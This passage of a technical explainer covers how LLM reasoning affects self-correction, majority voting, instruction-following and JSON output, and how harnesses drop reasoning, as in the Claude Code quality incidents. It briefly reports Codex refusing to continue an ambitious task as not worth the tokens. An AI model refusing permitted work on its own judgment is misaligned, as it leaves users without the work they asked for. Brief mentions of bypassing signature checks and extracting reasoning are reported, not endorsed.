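Tsui calculates a model's "blind spot" by dividing its success rate at correcting its own errors by its success rate at correcting the user's errors, then subtracting the result from one. For example, a model that corrects 28% of its own errors and 80% of the user's has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average for the 14 models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

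Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models often had the knowledge to correct it. Tsui traces the problem to training data, since ordinary fine-tuning examples rarely contain correction words such as "wait" or "however", while traces from reasoning models contain many. Every answer in this test began with an error, so the test didn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

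The finding suggests putting a trace into a new conversation and presenting it as someone else's work, though this won't catch every mistake. When Tsui presented models with mistakes they had made naturally, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

Letting a model choose between two of its own answers is also risky. Shen and Yao collected cases where Qwen3-8B's intermediate answer differed from its final one, then asked the same model to pick between them without labelling either. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time. When only the intermediate answer was right, the model picked it in 6.7% of cases on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR. Shen and Yao interpret this as a preference for longer reasoning, but a model that worked out the same wrong answer again would make the same choice.

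For exact calculations, a tool is much more reliable than a second opinion. Guo and colleagues gave 12 models access to a program that solves the list-ordering puzzles. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, accuracy rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. Telling the models the ideal number of steps raised accuracy by only 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points.

The program solved the whole puzzle, so the models only had to pass it the right input and copy the result. Their remaining errors came from formatting and transcription. The shop can similarly have the model extract the prices and discounts and use ordinary code to calculate the refund. The shop still needs to check the extracted numbers, because wrong prices will produce a wrong refund.

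### Voting over several samples

Self-consistency is a majority vote over several samples. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each independent sample is right with probability p. With five samples, the vote is right if at least three are:

$$P(\text{vote right}) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

| Accuracy of one sample | Five votes | 21 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 83% |
| 40% | 32% | 17% |

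Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, so it helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.

This formula uses the model's accuracy on a single question, so plugging in an average over many questions can be misleading. If a model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, its average is 60%. Five votes raise the first group to 94% but lower the second to 32%, so overall accuracy rises only to 63%. If the model always gives the same answer to each question, voting changes nothing.

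With more than two possible answers, the right one can win even if it gets less than half the votes. Shen and Yao describe this with a "truth margin":

$$\Delta = p - \kappa(1 - p)$$

Here κ is the share of wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. With p = 0.4 and the wrong votes split evenly between two answers, the margin is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1, so more votes improve accuracy. If all the wrong votes go to one answer, the margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and more votes reduce accuracy.

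Shen and Yao examined questions on which a vote of 20 samples had failed and found that the wrong answers often agreed, sometimes unanimously. This is partly because of how they chose the questions, since a vote is most likely to fail when the wrong answers agree. Still, the shop shouldn't treat a unanimous vote as proof. Sinha and colleagues found that voting only slightly increased the number of steps a model could complete.

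Different models may make different mistakes, so Shen and Yao used three other models when Qwen3-4B's intermediate and final answers disagreed. Each model answered the question without seeing either of Qwen3-4B's answers, and a simple rule combined their votes. The intermediate and final answers disagreed on only about 17% of questions. Average accuracy rose by 3.05 points, and on MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, it rose from 59.0% to 66.0%.

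The three helpers included DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, both far larger than Qwen3-4B. Part of the gain may therefore come from the helpers' strength rather than their variety. Before building a panel, a developer should check whether sending the same questions to the strongest helper alone works as well.

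## How reasoning interferes with exact instructions and output formats

Suppose the shop also has its model write replies to customers. Each reply must stay under 80 words and end with the phrase "The Lamp Desk", and the model must return it as JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The model can calculate the refund correctly and still add a friendly sentence after the closing phrase, or run out of tokens before writing the last bracket. Reasoning makes some of these errors more common and others less common.

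### Prompting a model to reason

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answering with a step-by-step prompt on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three rules that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. The 1,150 instructions in ComplexBench are more complicated, and a response that breaks one rule can automatically fail others that depend on it.

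With reasoning, 13 of 14 models followed fewer rules on IFEval, and every model did worse on ComplexBench. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had the largest drop on IFEval, from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, slightly below the 85.2% of DeepSeek-V3, though the two also differ in training.

Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 samples to see what reasoning had changed. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording rules, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

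In one of their examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to repeat the request and then name a fashion company. It skipped the repetition when it answered directly but followed both rules when it reasoned first. In its reasoning trace it chose the name "Cipher", but its answer proposed "Thread". The scoring program checks only whether the rules were followed, so it counted the response as a complete success.

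### Turning built-in thinking on and off

A step-by-step prompt changes the wording of the request as well as the amount of reasoning. Senthil Kumar (2026) avoided this in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* by running the same Qwen3 models on the same IFEval prompts with built-in thinking on and off. The only difference was an empty thinking block, which the software inserts before the answer to switch thinking off. A prompt passed only if the final answer followed all its rules.

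| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Prompts corrected | Prompts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48% | 58.96% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01% | 70.61% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05% | 73.75% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52% | 75.97% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16% | 73.94% | 4.6% | 6.8% |

With thinking, accuracy fell by only 0.55 to 3.52 points, but 10% to 20% of responses changed between correct and incorrect. On the 14-billion-parameter model, 26 responses went from incorrect to correct and 29 went the other way, a net loss of three. Some of these changes may be noise.

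Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 kinds of rule into three groups, based on how Qwen3 responded and what each rule requires:

- Planning rules concern the answer as a whole, such as a minimum word count or a limit on how often a letter appears. Thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points.
- Precision rules fail after a single slip, such as one comma, one capital letter or a word after the required closing phrase. Thinking lowered the pass rate by 8.5 points.
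- Neutral rules, which include JSON format, showed no consistent change.

Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing how Qwen3 had done, which partly guarantees the result on Qwen3. Applying the same groups to four of Tencent's Hunyuan models was a fairer test. In all four, thinking raised the pass rate on Planning rules by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered it on Precision rules by 5.3 to 9.6 points.

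Yet three of the Hunyuan models improved overall, by 1.48 to 3.33 points, and the fourth stayed level. Their Precision losses were about as large as Qwen3's, but their Planning gains were roughly two to four times as large, and they improved a little on the Neutral rules. It is unclear why they gained more, but they generally scored lower without thinking, so they may have had more room to improve. A developer who compared only the averages would conclude that thinking helps one family and harms the other, and would miss that it makes exact wording less reliable in both.

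### How much of the loss comes from longer answers

Longer answers have more chances to break a Precision rule. If each word had a 0.1% chance of introducing a banned comma, a 170-word answer would avoid commas 84% of the time and a 237-word answer 79% of the time. With thinking on, Qwen3's final answers were 11 to 67 words longer on average. In all but the smallest model, the median length hardly changed, so a minority of answers must have become much longer.

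To see how much the difference in length mattered, Senthil Kumar kept only the pairs in which the answers with and without thinking had similar word counts. The Precision loss shrank from 8.5 points to 1.6 when the counts differed by no more than 30%, to 1.8 with a 20% limit, and to 2.3 with a 10% limit. The Planning gain stayed between 3.6 and 4.7 points.

This doesn't prove that length caused three quarters of the Precision loss, because extra length can also come from the mistake itself. Adding an explanation after the required closing phrase, for example, both breaks the rule and lengthens the answer, and the matching then drops that failure from the comparison. The matched pairs also made up only 24% to 58% of the data.

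### Traces that discuss a rule the answer breaks

Models sometimes plan in detail how to follow an instruction and then break it. Qwen3-1.7B was asked for two poems with at least 300 words in total and planned 150 words for each. Its answer ended with "Word count: 300" but had only 247 words. Qwen3-4B had to write an employee evaluation using the letter i fewer than six times. It went through its planned headings letter by letter and reported five i's, but the full text contained 69.

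Senthil Kumar used a small search model to rate how relevant each trace was to the rule in question. These ratings had almost no correlation with success for Planning rules (0.02) and a slightly negative one for Precision rules (−0.05). A trace that discusses the 80-word limit is therefore poor evidence that the shop's reply stays within it, but ordinary code can check this by counting the words.

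Another experiment used activation patching, which copies internal activity from a run that passed into one that failed. The copied activity was recorded while the model read the prompt, before it wrote anything. For 52% of the Precision flips and 31% of the Planning flips, at least one patch repaired the failure. According to the paper, this suggests that gains on Planning rules depend more on the written trace.

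The design of this test makes that conclusion doubtful. In a model like Qwen3, the activity at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. The two prompts are identical until the empty thinking block at the end, and the patches covered only the identical part, so they should have changed almost nothing. The repairs may come from tiny rounding differences between runs. If so, many of the flips are fragile, and rerunning the failed cases without a patch would show how many.

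### Too little attention or too much

Li and colleagues looked for the cause of broken rules in the model's attention. They measured how much weight the model gave to the words of the rules while it wrote its answer, averaged over those words and over all attention heads. They then subtracted the value with reasoning from the value without it:

$$\Delta\beta = \bar\beta_{\text{direct}} - \bar\beta_{\text{reasoning}}$$

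The difference was usually positive, meaning the model paid less attention to the rules after reasoning. In the plotted results for the small Qwen2.5 model, the drop was larger when reasoning had made the answer worse. Some drop is inevitable, because a head's attention weights add up to one and a reasoning trace adds text that takes a share of them. That alone doesn't explain why the drop was larger when the answer got worse, especially since longer traces weren't associated with worse results.

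Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found the opposite pattern, in which added instructions can make a model worse at solving problems. They took problems that a model had solved and turned features of its correct answers into rules about length, keywords, style, method and structure. They then added five such rules to each problem and ran the model again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96.7% of the maths problems, 92.6% of the programming problems and 85.0% of the questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4.1-mini solved only 50.8% of the programming problems it had solved before.

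The test starts with problems the model got right, so any change to the prompt can only lower this score. When Qi and colleagues only made maths problems wordier, six models lost 2 to 7 points, compared with 9 to 14 points when they added rules. The rules themselves therefore seem to lower the score, but by less than the headline figures.

The attention test identified the smallest set of words that received half of a head's attention and checked whether words from the rules were over-represented in it. On maths problems, the rules received more attention in failed answers than in successful ones, especially towards the end.

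The two findings are compatible because they concern different failures. Li and colleagues counted broken rules, while Qi and colleagues counted wrong solutions, including those that followed every rule. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a long, neatly structured solution and then added 40, 36 and 46 to get 86 instead of 122. The measurements also differ, since Li and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning across all layers, and Qi and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions in the last four layers.

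Neither result proves that attention caused the failures. For example, a model may attend to the rules more often when it is already doing badly on the task. The shop should score the refund amount separately from whether the reply follows the writing rules, since a reply can get either one right without the other.

### Deciding case by case whether to reason

Li and colleagues tested four ways to recover the lost accuracy. They put corrected examples in the prompt, had the model review its first answer (self-reflection), let the model choose whether to reason, or trained a separate classifier to make that choice. These are some of the IFEval results:

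| Model | Direct answering | Reasoning | Self-reflection | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9% | 79.5% | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 65.1% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% |

The paper recommends the classifier as the most consistent method, but measures improvement against reasoning on every prompt. Compared with never reasoning, the classifier did worse on IFEval for 10 of the 13 models with published scores. On ComplexBench, the two approaches scored about the same. If a task needs no reasoning, answering directly is simpler and usually at least as good.

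A classifier makes more sense when some requests need reasoning to get the content right. But its training labels would have to include correctness, whereas Li and colleagues trained theirs only on whether the answer followed the rules. Each model also needs its own classifier.

Self-reflection beat direct answering for 7 of the 13 models on IFEval, but it required a second call. On ComplexBench, it usually made the reasoned answers worse. When the models chose whether to reason, they did so too often. The corrected examples were the riskiest fix, lowering Llama 3.1 70B's score from 77.3% to 44.5%. This fits the earlier evidence that long worked examples can do harm.

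### Broken JSON and cut-off answers

A reply that breaks the word limit still reaches the customer, but broken JSON can stop the shop's software. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, had 13 models read descriptions of household scenes and return the objects and their locations as JSON. An output was valid if a program could parse it and find the two required lists. A prompt to think step by step lowered the share of valid outputs for 11 of the 13 models:

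| Model | Direct prompt | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70.4% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 82.8% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.0% | 63.1% |

Pan and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning used up tokens the model needed for the JSON. This is likely but untested. The parser may also have rejected complete JSON because reasoning came before it. Reading a few failures would usually show the cause. A cut-off answer ends with its brackets still open, and many providers report when a model reaches its token limit. If the parser caused the failure, the JSON is complete but has other text around it.

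Built-in thinking avoids the parser problem if the harness removes the trace before reading the answer. This may be why thinking had no consistent effect on JSON format in Qwen3. The answer can still be cut off, though. If a 4,000-token limit covers both thinking and answer, a model that uses 3,900 tokens for thinking has only 100 left for the JSON.

Output cut off at the token limit can also look like poor reasoning. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a practical guide, describes a Qwen score of 0.272 that seemed impossibly low because the model's thinking had hit the limit, much as MedGemma's 256-token limit distorted its exam results. Before comparing accuracy, a developer should count how many outputs ended at the limit, then raise the limit and rerun those cases.

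### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Some systems guarantee valid JSON by enforcing a schema, a description of the fields and the values they may contain. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the format, and the model picks from the rest:

$$p_{\text{enforced}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is allowed}]$$

Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 98% and an opening bracket 2%. If the schema allows only the bracket, the bracket's probability becomes 100%. The model then has to continue from a token it would rarely have produced, and it may be unable to reason before answering.

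Asking for a format seems to lower accuracy more than blocking tokens to enforce it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models, with thinking off, for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For the six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Even without enforcement, 24.1% of the answers that had been right in free text became wrong. Among newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only asked for a format.

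Enforcing a format can still lower scores for particular models or formats. GPT-5.4-nano handled enforced JSON well but lost 59.4 points on maths with enforced XML. *Inference for Reasoning Models* measured a drop of 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. By contrast, *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that enforcement consistently improved results when the prompt asked for exactly the format the schema required. Mismatched prompts may explain some of the large losses elsewhere, so checking for a mismatch is a sensible first step.

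Output formats may do the most damage when they leave no room for reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 10% of a set of hard maths problems when it was forced to answer through a function call, whose fields it filled in without reasoning first. With a long JSON schema in the prompt, it solved 34%, which was 26 points below ordinary chain of thought. A light JSON mode without a schema lowered accuracy by about nine points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

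One fix is to add a reasoning field before the answer field in the schema. Even then, reasoning inside JSON can work less well than reasoning in free text, according to *Constrained Decoding*.

### Formatting in a second call

A developer can let the model answer freely, then use a second call to convert the answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this recovered most of the lost accuracy. On writing tasks, Qwen3-32B's quality score fell by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but by 0.5 when it wrote plain text first and then converted it.

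Lee and colleagues also report that built-in thinking recovers much of the loss, except on the writing tasks, where Qwen3-32B still lost 8.4 points with thinking on. In those tasks the model still had to write the final text and the LaTeX together, even though its thinking was separate. Two calls don't always help either. With thinking on, the small SmolLM3-3B lost 12.9 points with two calls and 6.5 with one.

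The second call can also introduce errors. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) found that results depended strongly on the model and prompt used for the conversion. It proposes a single call instead, in which the model reasons freely and then writes a trigger that turns on format enforcement. This always produced a valid format and added only 5 to 20 tokens, but a model can write the trigger too early and cut its reasoning short.

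For the shop, the second call should receive the finished reply and an instruction to copy it rather than solve the problem again. Code can then check that the refund amount hasn't changed. If the reply needs only one or two fields, code can build the JSON directly, without a second call.

### Checking and trying again

A harness can also check each output and retry if it is invalid. If attempts were independent, three tries would give at least one valid output 99.2% of the time for Gemma 3 27B, which produces valid output on 80.4% of single attempts, and 20% of the time for Mistral-7B, which does so on 7.3%. Real failures tend to cluster on the same difficult inputs, so retries will usually help less than this. Repeating a call that hit its token limit may produce another cut-off answer unless the developer raises the limit or lowers the reasoning effort.

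The retry should include the error message, which identifies the rule the model broke. Some rules are better left to code. For example, code can add "The Lamp Desk" to the end of every reply, which removes one of the Precision rules that the model follows less reliably when it thinks.

A retry loop that checks only the format will accept a wrong refund amount if the JSON is valid. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies this as the main danger for small models, because a wrong answer that fits the schema raises no error. The shop's code should recalculate the refund from the order record before sending the reply.

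## What happens when software drops or limits the reasoning

A model that uses tools needs its reasoning from earlier steps, unlike one that answers a single message and is then finished. That reasoning is available only if the harness has kept it. If the harness loses it, or a setting cuts it short, the answers can get worse even though the model's weights and the user's prompt haven't changed.

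### How a harness carries reasoning through a task

To use a tool, a model writes a request, such as one to look up an order, and stops. The harness runs the lookup and calls the model again with the conversation so far and the result. Nothing else carries over between calls, so the model has only that history to continue from.

Suppose one of the shop's customers has returned one of two lamps and asks how much money is due. After two lookups, the history might contain these entries:

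| Entry | Content | If the harness strips reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much do I get back for the lamp? | Kept |
| Reasoning | I need to know what the customer paid. | Lost |
| Tool request | Look up the order | Kept |
| Tool result | Two lamps at £40 each, £10 off for spending over £75 | Kept |
| Reasoning | The customer paid £70. One lamp alone doesn't earn the discount, so it costs £40 and the refund is £30. I still have to check that the other lamp has arrived. | Lost |
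| Tool request | Check returns | Kept |
| Tool result | One lamp received | Kept |

With the full history, the model only has to write the reply. Without the reasoning, it has the results of both lookups but not the calculation, so it has to work out the refund again and may mistakenly use the £40 on the order. In a longer task, it may also repeat a search it had already ruled out.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, puts the difference in a formula. At step t, the model writes reasoning r and a tool request a, and the tool returns a result o. If H is the history and ⊕ means "followed by", the full and stripped histories are:

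$$H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus (r_t, a_t) \oplus o_t \qquad\qquad H_{t+1}^{\text{drop}} = H_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t$$

### What the missing reasoning costs

MiniMax released its M2 model in October 2025 and soon noticed that many users' software was discarding the reasoning. MiniMax (2025) published scores with and without it:

| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
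| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

The 23-point loss on Tau² is large, but the 2.2-point loss on SWE-bench Verified could be mostly noise. The losses may differ because a coding agent leaves much of its work in files it can reread, while a customer-service agent's conclusions about a policy may exist only in its reasoning.

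MiniMax's later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, doesn't fit that explanation well. In an ablation (an experiment that removes part of a system to measure its effect), MiniMax stripped the reasoning from earlier turns before every call. Keeping the reasoning helped consistently, and software engineering and deep search were among the tasks that gained most. The series had newer models by then, and the coding tasks may have been longer.

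The loss also seems to depend on the model. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, measured a 30% drop on its own benchmark when it removed the reasoning from GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's coding model. Cursor compares this with the 3% drop OpenAI observed for the general-purpose GPT-5 on SWE-bench. The benchmarks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Cursor regards Codex as especially dependent on its earlier reasoning. Without that reasoning, the model lost track of subgoals, called tools in the wrong order and repeated earlier steps.

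The Decoder reports that GPT-5's score on a retail customer-service benchmark rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when OpenAI moved it to a newer programming interface and passed along its earlier reasoning. Some of that gain could come from the interface itself. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to think between tool calls, found that keeping the reasoning helped on all seven of its benchmarks, though by only 3.2% on MATH500.

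Nearly all these figures come from companies testing their own models or products. They all show a loss, but a developer can't use them to predict its size on another model.

### Interfaces with no place for reasoning

MiniMax blamed the problem on incompatible programming interfaces. Many applications call models through OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which had no way to send reasoning back in a later request. Anthropic's format did, but many applications that used it still left the reasoning out, and developers had put less work into supporting models other than Claude.

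OpenAI's documentation supports this account. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to the company's open-weight models, acknowledges that Chat Completions has no official specification for chain of thought. It asks developers to follow a convention from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and put the text in a separate "reasoning" field.

MiniMax added a similar field to its own version of the format and helped OpenRouter, Ollama, Cline and others support it. A developer who adds a new model to an old harness by changing only the model name can still introduce this bug. The requests succeed and the answers look normal, so the model just seems to perform below its published scores.

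### Three changes to Claude Code

The best-documented case comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become less intelligent, forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Introduced | Ended | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
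| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Misjudged setting |
| Old reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Coding bug |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Misjudged setting |

Only the deletion was a bug in the code. The effort setting and the word limits worked as designed, but Anthropic underestimated how much harm they would do. The model's weights did not cause any of the three problems.

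Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. Its staff didn't run into the problems in their own work, and its evaluations didn't reproduce them. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent. By Anthropic's dates, only the first two changes overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls all three overlapping. During those 12 days, the model did less reasoning in some sessions and also retained less of it.

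### The lower default effort

Claude Opus 4.6 launched in Claude Code in February with reasoning effort set to high by default. It sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks, which seemed a fair trade. The loss may have been larger on hard tasks, though, and those may be the ones people most want a coding agent for.

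Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible with a startup notice and a selector, but most people stayed on medium. After more complaints, it restored the higher default on 7 April. As of its report, the default was "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and "high" for the other models. Although longer reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one, Anthropic believes that more thinking generally improves the output, and users preferred to choose lower effort themselves for simple jobs.

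### The bug that kept deleting reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps earlier reasoning in the history, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. It also uses prompt caching, which stores the processed form of a prompt to make the next call cheaper. The stored copy expires after a period of inactivity, and the next call must process the whole history again. According to InfoQ, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme case of a user who returns after an hour to a 900,000-token session, where reprocessing could use a large share of the user's allowance.

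On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce this cost. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to delete the old reasoning once, then go back to keeping everything. It used an existing setting, described in Anthropic's *Context editing*, that keeps the reasoning from only as many recent turns as the developer specifies. Claude Code set that number to one.

The code never turned the setting off. Suppose a user returns at turn 21, and each turn contains one block of reasoning. By turn 30, the history should include the reasoning from turns 20 to 29. With the bug, it included only the block from turn 29. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the message counted as a new turn, and even the reasoning for the current job disappeared.

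The model kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning on record, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The constant deletions also changed the prompt, so it no longer matched the stored copies. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast.

The change passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use. Several things had hidden it:

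- It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
- An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce.
- A separate change to the display of reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version.

To catch this bug, a test would also have had to send more than one request after the break. The first request was supposed to delete old reasoning, so the bug appeared only when later requests deleted it too.

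Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April. It later gave the faulty code changes to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. Anthropic is therefore giving the reviewer access to more repositories.

### The word limits

Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. The new prompt also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

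Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss, because it covered too narrow a set of evaluations. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the limits did harm. These applied to visible text and not to the model's thinking, but an agent's remarks between tool calls also stay in the history and can serve as notes. With a limit of 25 words, the model may leave out information it needs later. It may also have applied the demand for brevity to the work itself. Cursor saw something similar when it told Codex to save tokens. The model sometimes refused to continue an ambitious task on the grounds that it wasn't worth the tokens.

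Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt. It also plans to give changes that might reduce intelligence a longer trial period and a gradual release, and to have more employees use the same version as customers. The broader evaluations would probably have caught the problem with the word limits, but catching the deletion bug required a test that resumes an old session and inspects what the harness sends.

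InfoQ reports that an outside analysis by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, with 234,760 tool calls, found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing straight away. The logs are useful evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but they aren't enough to determine how much each change contributed. Anthropic hasn't confirmed every claim in the analysis.

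### What current interfaces accept

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models' raw reasoning secret. They return it in encrypted form, and the harness has to send it back unaltered. The three companies respond differently when it is missing:

| Interface | Missing during a tool task | Missing from earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Responses) | Developers report an error | No error |
| Anthropic (Messages) | No error, but the reasoning is gone | No error |
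| Google (Gemini 3) | Error | No error, but answers may get worse |

Anthropic's treatment of missing blocks is the easiest to overlook because it causes no error. Anthropic's *Thinking* requires developers to return every thinking block during a tool task. Yet Albert (2025), in *Extended thinking with tool use*, notes that the interface accepts a request without them, and Claude then continues without that reasoning. An altered block does cause an error.

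Two other mistakes are easy to make with Claude. A harness that keeps only "thinking" blocks loses the "redacted_thinking" blocks. If a developer switches thinking on or off in the middle of a tool task, the API disables thinking for that request without returning an error.

Google's *Thought signatures* describes stricter rules for Gemini 3. Each step of the current tool task must include the encrypted signature that came with its first tool request, or the API rejects the call. Google doesn't check signatures from earlier turns. Developers can bypass the check with a dummy value, but Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* calls this a last resort because it makes the model perform worse.

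With OpenAI's Responses API, the harness can refer to a stored response or send the whole history. Developers can choose whether the model sees reasoning from all turns or only the current one. GPT-5.6 models default to all turns and earlier models default to the current turn, so switching models can change which reasoning the model sees. Developers can check each response to see which mode applied.

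Intermediate messages from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also carry a label that distinguishes progress updates from final answers. If the harness drops the label, an update such as "I'll check the order first" can look like the final answer, and the agent may stop too early.

### Editing the history or changing models

Newer interfaces also check the text that came before the reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2, changing the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message invalidates the later thinking blocks, and the request can fail. According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, the check protects against people who edit conversations to extract the reasoning and train other models on it. It covers every account on Fable 5.2, but on Opus 5.5 and several other models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026.

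Developers also edit histories for legitimate reasons. For example, if the shop's harness updates the stock level in its system prompt before every call, each update invalidates all the earlier reasoning. The shop can avoid this by adding the new stock level at the end of the conversation instead. Anthropic also lets developers drop the invalid reasoning blocks and continue, but warns that this can greatly increase the number of output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap.

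OpenAI has had a similar rule since GPT-6.2. If the harness rewrites an earlier tool result, the interface removes the reasoning that followed it. Both companies list such removals in a response field called "input_transformations", which developers can log.

Switching models can have the same effect. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's thinking, so a harness that switches to Opus partway through a task loses that reasoning while Opus is in use. According to the developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, Fable can read it again after a switch back if the harness has kept sending it. Reasoning from OpenAI's models likewise carries over only within a model family.

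### When to discard old reasoning

Old reasoning takes up space in the context window, and the developer pays for it as input. OpenAI recommends limiting the model to reasoning from the current turn when it no longer needs the older reasoning. Anthropic allows developers to omit thinking from earlier turns when no tools are involved, though it recommends sending everything and letting the API filter it. For long sessions that run short of space, Anthropic offers a setting that clears old thinking, the same one that Claude Code misapplied.

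Privacy is another reason to delete the reasoning. If a shop removes a card number from the conversation history, Anthropic advises also removing every thinking block produced after the number first appeared, because the encrypted text may contain it.

Anthropic states that keeping earlier reasoning does not hurt Claude's performance, but this may not hold for every model. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash on four kinds of conversation without tools. Keeping earlier reasoning lowered average scores for social role play, emotional support and persuading people to donate, and raised them only for bargaining. The other person's replies may quickly make old plans obsolete, and old reasoning can also preserve mistakes.

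Discarding reasoning is therefore much safer at the end of a task than in the middle. For the shop, that means keeping the reasoning until the refund reply is finished, then testing whether answering the customer's next question requires it.

### Similar faults elsewhere

Software that the developer didn't write can also drop reasoning. In March 2026, a contributor to vLLM (2026), a widely used program for running open models, reported that the program was deleting reasoning from earlier turns even when the application had sent it back, and proposed a fix. According to an answer, apparently from a support bot, in the forum thread *can we preserve reasoning state across turns for multi-turn conversations*, vLLM now keeps the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

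A user of Google's agent software described a related fault in the forum post *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*. The software appeared to remove the signatures when it saved a session to a database, and Google's interface rejected the session when the user reloaded it. This is only one person's diagnosis, but it shows why a strict check is useful, since the same fault with Claude could have gone unnoticed.

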